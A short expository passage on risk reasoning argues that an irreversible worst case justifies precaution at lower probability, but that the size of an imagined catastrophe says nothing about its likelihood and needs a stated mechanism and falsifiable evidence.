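An irreversible worst case also makes missing a real danger worse relative to raising a false alarm, which gives people a reason to take precautions at a lower probability than they would for a meltdown. But the severity of an outcome does not show how likely it is. Anyone can imagine a catastrophe large enough to outweigh every benefit, so a speaker who relies on the size of the disaster still has to explain how it could happen and what evidence would count against that claim.
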